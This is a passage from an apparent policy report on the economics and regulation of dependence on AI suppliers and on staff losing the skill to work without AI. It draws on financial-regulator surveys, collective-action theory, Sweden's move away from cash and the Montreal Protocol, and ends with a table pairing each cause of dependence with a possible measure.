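Financial regulators have gone further than most in tracking dependence on AI suppliers but are still at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Many asked firms how much of their AI came from outside suppliers, but the Board found little evidence that anyone had examined in depth how easily a firm could replace that AI.

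The Board suggests tracking the share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers, the incidents affecting them, and the number of critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones. It also suggests comparing the price and performance of widely used models to see whether substitutes exist. Even the share from outside suppliers is hard to measure, because some firms count an outside model they have modified as their own.

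Some of the best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the results.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Most important AI systems that came from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
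| AI systems that firms rated as most important | 16% | 7% |

Firms reported more of these important systems in 2026 than in 2024, so the number that came from outside must have risen by more than half, even though the last row might suggest that dependence is shrinking, unless a change in which firms answered explains the difference. Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of outside systems, compared with 77% for their own, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Firms that know so little about outside systems may not know whether their backup supplier shares a cloud with their main one.

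These figures describe suppliers and contracts, but they do not show whether a firm's staff could do the work themselves. The Board's main list of indicators for supplier dependence does not show this either. Three simple measures would cover both supplier dependence and the staff's ability to do the work. The table applies them to the two invented firms, assuming that the office has found a second supplier on a separate cloud.

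| Indicator | The office | The second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks needed to restore normal output by hand | 104 | 13 |
| Staff who can write ten documents a week unaided | 1 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Independent AI suppliers | 2 | 1 |

A regulator should count suppliers that share a cloud or a model as one. Otherwise, the office would appear safer just because it had more suppliers.

The share of capable staff is the easiest of the three to measure. A bank with 2,000 caseworkers could choose 50 at random, give them a day's ordinary cases without AI, and have someone grade the results without knowing who had used AI. If 30 passed, the true share would probably lie between about 46% and 74%. The bank should not announce the names in advance, or people would practise just for the test. The time needed to restore output is harder to measure, because no firm will stop using AI for two years to find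 out. Managers can estimate it from how long newcomers take to train and how many people could teach them.

### Why firms spend too little on this

Weekly practice without AI would cost the office £12,700 a year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that it loses AI for a long time, and that being prepared would then save the office £300,000 and its clients another £600,000. On average, practice would save £18,000 a year, which is more than it costs. But the office's own share is only £6,000, less than half the cost, so its managers will sensibly refuse. They would agree if they could charge clients for the other £12,000.

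Managers may also leave before they see the benefit. At 2% a year, someone who runs the office for five years has only about a 10% chance of facing such a loss, while the cost of practice appears in every year's accounts. After the worldwide Outlook outage in November, PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Outlook Outage Exposes Tech Dependencies CFOs Aren’t Pricing In* (2026) made a similar complaint about finance chiefs and technology in general.

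A firm that kept practising without AI could do very well if AI disappeared, because its rivals would be unable to deliver and prices would rise. But it would have to survive until then. The practice would add about £1.60 to the cost of each document, and the office makes only about £4 profit on each. Its clients could not see any difference in the documents, so a rival that skipped the practice could offer what looked like the same contract for less.

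## Changing the incentives, and precedents for reversal

An office that pays to keep its writers in practice can lose clients to a rival that does not. Preventing this requires changing what the rival gains by skipping the practice, which can be done without directing every firm's use of AI. Members of a group can hold each other to a norm, groups such as unions and employers can sign agreements, and governments can pass laws.

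### Why small groups cooperate more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in large groups often fail to pay for something they all want. Each person gets only a small share of the benefit from their own contribution, and can free ride by enjoying what others pay for. In the earlier training example, a junior writer cost £60,000 to train and was worth £90,000 to the trade. A firm that employed every writer would gain £30,000 by training one. If two equal firms shared the benefit, each would get only £45,000 from a junior it trained, which is less than the cost, so neither would pay.

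Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive. Compulsion need not cost much. The office expected to recover £30,000 of the £60,000 it would spend on training a junior, so it would train one if somebody covered the other £30,000. A trade of 1,000 writers that needs 25 newcomers a year could cover that with an annual levy of £750 per writer. Employers in British construction have paid a training levy since the 1960s.

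The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that managed without an outside authority. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who fought over the best spots until their cooperative began listing the sites and drawing lots for them each September. Each boat moved to the next site every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to catch because the crew whose turn it was would find another boat already there. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear membership, rules that members help to write, monitoring, and penalties that start small.

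Hila attributes part of this success to repeated dealings, which let people reward those who cooperate. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, programs did well by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

The same reasoning applies to the two firms choosing whether to keep their skills or delegate. Each earns 3 a year if both keep their skills and 2 if both delegate. A firm that delegates alone earns 4 until its rival notices and follows. If noticing takes *k* years, both firms have reason to keep their skills only if *d*^*k* is at least ½, where *d* is the value today of £1 of next year's profit. That £1 must be worth at least 50p today if the rival notices after one year, and at least 93p if it takes ten. A boat at the wrong site is easy to spot, but clients may take years to discover that a firm's writers can no longer write without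 AI. Publishing the results of unaided tests would expose cheating sooner.

An office team or a hospital department has much in common with Alanya. Freelancers who write cover letters with AI, and programmers who no longer post on Stack Overflow, are closer to Olson's large groups, because they are mostly strangers and nobody can see who used AI. Competing firms fall in between. Their trade association could test members' staff, but an agreement to limit automation might break competition law.

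### What rules on AI have achieved so far

In 2023, many academic journals began asking authors to disclose AI use. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had adopted an AI policy, yet AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in those journals as in the rest. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed AI use. Disclosure rules ask authors to report something that may count against them, and authors risk little by not reporting it. The American Association for Cancer Research banned its peer reviewers from using AI in late 2023. The amount of review text that a detector flagged as AI-written fell by half, then more than doubled by early 2024. Detectors make mistakes, but a constant error rate would not produce that rebound.

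Unions can monitor an employer more closely than a journal can monitor its authors. After a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America and the Hollywood studios agreed in September 2023 that studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, cannot use that material to reduce a writer's credit, and cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may still use AI if the studio consents, so the agreement protects their position more than their ability to write without AI. Its effect on jobs is hard to isolate. The guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, but the strike and cuts in commissioning probably explain much of the drop.

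Since 2018, people in the European Union have had a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to serious decisions that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this to credit scores when lenders rely on them heavily. But involving a person may change little. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was hardly more than symbolic. The researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Officials who only approve the machine's answers also get no practice at deciding, and to keep that skill they would have to decide some cases before seeing the machine's answer.

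Schools have found it hard to enforce restrictions on their own. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, but students could still use it at home, and the city dropped the policy in May. During China's university entrance exams in June 2025, several AI companies switched off the features that let users photograph a question and get an answer. For those days, a few companies imposed a restriction that thousands of schools could not have enforced themselves. This made cheating harder, but it does not show that students had learned more.

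Some employers have brought people back. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again. It kept using AI, and later that year it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot. Its union challenged the decision, saying that calls were rising, and the bank reversed it the next month. Both companies changed course while experienced staff were still easy to find, but an employer that waited ten years might not be able to find them.

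### When to act

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can see its effects clearly. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve this dilemma, and recommended choices that people could later undo cheaply.

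The earlier example of a company with 100 writers and a tipping point at 50 users shows how quickly dependence can become harder to reverse. When 51 writers use AI, persuading two to stop is enough to send use back down to ten. Three months later, 58 use it and nine must stop together. After six months, 90 use it and 41 must stop together. Reversal gets harder even when the number of users no longer grows, because writers' skills fade and those who agree to stop must also retrain.

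Acting is therefore cheapest before the tipping point, when the evidence is weakest. This favours measures that are worth their cost even if the danger is unlikely. Weekly practice costs the office £12,700 a year. If the office gave up AI, its eight writers would produce 70 fewer documents a week, a loss of about £127,000 a year at £35 each. Suppose either measure would save the office and its clients £900,000 if they lost AI for a long time. Practice is then worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above 1.4% a year, while giving up AI is worthwhile only above 14%.

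Acting too early can also harm people directly. A hospital that refused AI for colonoscopies to protect its doctors' skills would probably miss more adenomas every day. The decline in skill it hoped to prevent is disputed, and matters only when the AI is off.

Limiting the use of AI puts an organization at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't do the same. The office, for example, would lose money on every document if it alone went back to unaided writing. A national law would bind its domestic competitors too, but clients could still buy from abroad. An early rule may also target the wrong thing. A 2023 rule about pasting text from a chatbot might not have covered the agents that now complete whole tasks.

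### How Sweden stopped using cash

Sweden's move away from cash is a close parallel to unplanned dependence on AI. According to *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, 40% of Swedes in 2010 had paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. The share fell to 10% in 2023 and to 5% in 2025, the latter in a survey of 2,008 people.

No authority ordered the change. Customers found it easier to pay by card or with Swish, a phone payment service that 91% of respondents had used in the month before the survey. Banks stopped handling cash at most of their branches. Shops could refuse notes and coins because Swedish law lets buyers and sellers agree on other terms.

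These choices reinforced one another. The government explains in its bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), that when fewer customers pay cash, each cash payment costs a shop more to handle, so the shop has less reason to accept cash. Customers whose cash is refused then have less reason to carry it. In a Riksbank survey, about a third of those who had wanted to pay cash in a shop said they had been refused. Almost half of respondents disliked the decline in cash use, although seven in ten households thought they could manage without cash.

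### A tipping point that shops did not follow

Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2018), in *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?*, tried to calculate when merchants would stop taking cash. They assumed that a shop accepts it as long as the profit on cash sales covers the cost of handling them. The break-even level of yearly cash sales is

*r*\* = *c*/(*x* − *v*)

where *c* is the fixed yearly cost of handling cash, *x* is the profit margin and *v* is the extra handling cost per krona. For an average shop, they put *c* at about SEK 175,000, *x* at 0.32 and *v* at 0.0027. Break-even sales are then about SEK 550,000, or roughly 7% of the shop's turnover of SEK 8.5 million.

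Cash made up 18% of sales in the survey, and its use had been falling by 15% a year. At that rate, the average shop would reach break-even on 24 March 2023. Half of the shops said they expected to stop taking cash by 2025. Only 10.9% of the shops contacted gave complete answers, but that was still 741 shops.

Customers' use of cash fell roughly as predicted. A fall of 15% a year would have brought cash down to about 4% of sales by late 2025, close to the Riksbank's figure of 5% of purchases. But most shops still accepted cash. Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026), a survey of 300 retailers by their trade association, found that 85% took cash in April 2026 and 78% did not expect to stop. Among food shops, 95% took cash, the same as in 2020, while among shops selling things people buy less often, such as clothes, the share had fallen from 88% to 75%.

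The model's assumption that a shop refusing cash would lose all its cash customers cannot explain the error. If only half of them left, the break-even level would be about 13% of turnover, and the average shop should have stopped accepting cash around the start of 2019. A better explanation is that merchants cared about more than the cost of each payment. They told Arvidsson and colleagues that their most important consideration was whether customers would resent the decision to refuse cash. The supposedly fixed cost also included nearly two hours of work a day, which probably shrank as shops had less cash to count.

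Jedlička points out that predictions can help to fulfil themselves, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A precise date for the end of cash might have had that effect, but most shops kept accepting cash. Estimates of tipping points for AI rest on less data and could be just as wrong about what people will do.

### What Sweden's rules achieved

Since January 2021, Sweden's six largest banks have had to provide enough places to withdraw cash that at most 0.3% of the population lives more than 25 kilometres by road from one. If the banks fall short, the fine for a bank of average size is SEK 5,000 for each person without adequate access. The banks have met this target every year, and the share of people living too far away fell from 0.25% in 2023 to 0.21% in spring 2025. But the number of places to withdraw cash fell by about 20% between 2020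 and 2025, and cash use continued to fall.

The target measures distance, so banks can meet it even when people can't get cash. Between May and September 2025, up to 30% of the machines run by the bank-owned company Bankomat were out of service at times, yet the banks still complied. The Riksbank explains that ICA supermarkets make up about 41% of the places the banks count. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only when the shop has enough in the till. The regulator calculated that the banks could close 838 machines in the three largest cities without breaking the rules.

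Sweden's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills to accept cash for payments of up to about SEK 5,900. A shop is exempt if it cannot keep its premises safe or if handling cash would force it to close, and it may refuse a particular payment for an acceptable reason. No authority supervises compliance, and there are no penalties.

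Sweden's Council on Legislation, which reviews bills, advised against the law, considering it unnecessary because these shops already took cash and ineffective because nobody would enforce it. The government replied that waiting until fewer shops accepted cash would probably mean larger changes and higher costs for them. Collingridge's dilemma leads to the same argument. The day before the law took effect, Ålandstidningen's *Trots ny lag* (2026) reported that some shops would go on refusing cash. Since nearly all food shops already accepted it, the law could not raise acceptance much. A fair test of the law is whether they still accept cash in several years, when even fewer customers may want to use it.

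Sweden also used an agreement to protect payments. In October 2025 the Riksbank, card companies and retailers agreed to make cards work without an internet connection for buying food, medicine and fuel, aiming to cover disruptions of up to seven days. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announced the wider service on 1 July 2026, but a real disruption will better show whether it works. The Riksbank also advises households to keep about SEK 1,000 in cash per adult.

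Sweden has therefore kept cash available without reversing the move away from it. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because a writer who has not drafted a contract for ten years may be unable to do it without AI, whereas using a banknote takes almost no skill. Regulators can also check a bank's coverage on a map, but they would have to test a firm's staff to find out what they can do without AI. Counting the writers on the payroll would not show this, just as counting supermarkets does not show whether their tills hold cash.

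### A phase-out with substitutes and a treaty

Countries have come much closer to full reversal with ozone-damaging chemicals, which manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Connected to India's *WMO finds ozone layer remains on track to recovery* reports that they have since phased out more than 99% of the production and consumption of the controlled chemicals. The ozone layer will take longer to recover. If current policies continue, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*.

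Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol much easier to accept, because people could keep their refrigerators. A few chemical companies made most of the harmful substances, and they could sell the replacements. The Multilateral Fund, described in WMO's *Expanding the Watch*, helped poorer countries with the costs.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed outside it, because its members may not trade in the controlled substances with non-members. A similar penalty would change the game between the two firms. Suppose that when one firm keeps its skills and its rival does not, the first firm's clients and partners lower the rival's payoff by 2.

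| | Second firm keeps skills | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Office keeps skills** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Office delegates** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The office now does better by keeping its skills if the second firm does the same, but it still does better by delegating if the second firm delegates. The penalty therefore makes cooperation stable once it exists, but does not start it. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. An agreement among firms could likewise take effect only after firms with most of the market had signed.

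Replacements can cause new problems. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too, and the WMO, the UN's weather agency, expects the cuts to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. A firm that replaces one AI supplier with another may similarly solve one problem but remain just as dependent on AI.

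The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold at a similar cost, but the main substitute for AI is human work, which firms often gave up because it cost more. Inspectors could track chemicals from a few factories, whereas millions of people use AI in ways nobody records. Governments also wanted to eliminate the chemicals, while most people who worry about dependence want to keep the benefits of AI. A treaty would therefore work better for a narrower aim, such as requiring hospitals and power companies to keep enough staff who can work without AI.

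### Matching measures to mechanisms

No single measure deals with every cause of dependence. The table pairs each mechanism with a measure that acts on it directly.

| Mechanism | Measure | Who would act | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms ignore the sales that their automation costs others | Tax on automated tasks | Government | A mathematical model |
| People keep using AI because colleagues do | Poll staff on what they prefer and publish the results | Employer or staff | Five of six groups switched in a laboratory experiment |
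| Leaving a supplier costs too much | Right to take data elsewhere | Government | Lower margins after US firms could keep toll-free numbers |
| Unused skills fade | Regular unaided work, with tests | Employer or professional body | Recent practice predicted pilots' accuracy |
| Employers leave training to their rivals | Training levy | Government or trade body | A long-standing levy in British construction, not a test of AI |
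| People stop sharing what they learn | Better pooling of human knowledge, with limits on AI accuracy as a costlier alternative | Online communities, professions or government | A mathematical model |
| Fallbacks disappear while AI works | Duty to keep a fallback and test it in use | Government | Swedish banks met a distance target while many cash machines were down |
| Firms or countries that hold back alone lose out | Agreement that starts when enough have joined and penalises outsiders | Trade bodies or governments | The Montreal Protocol, where substitutes were available |
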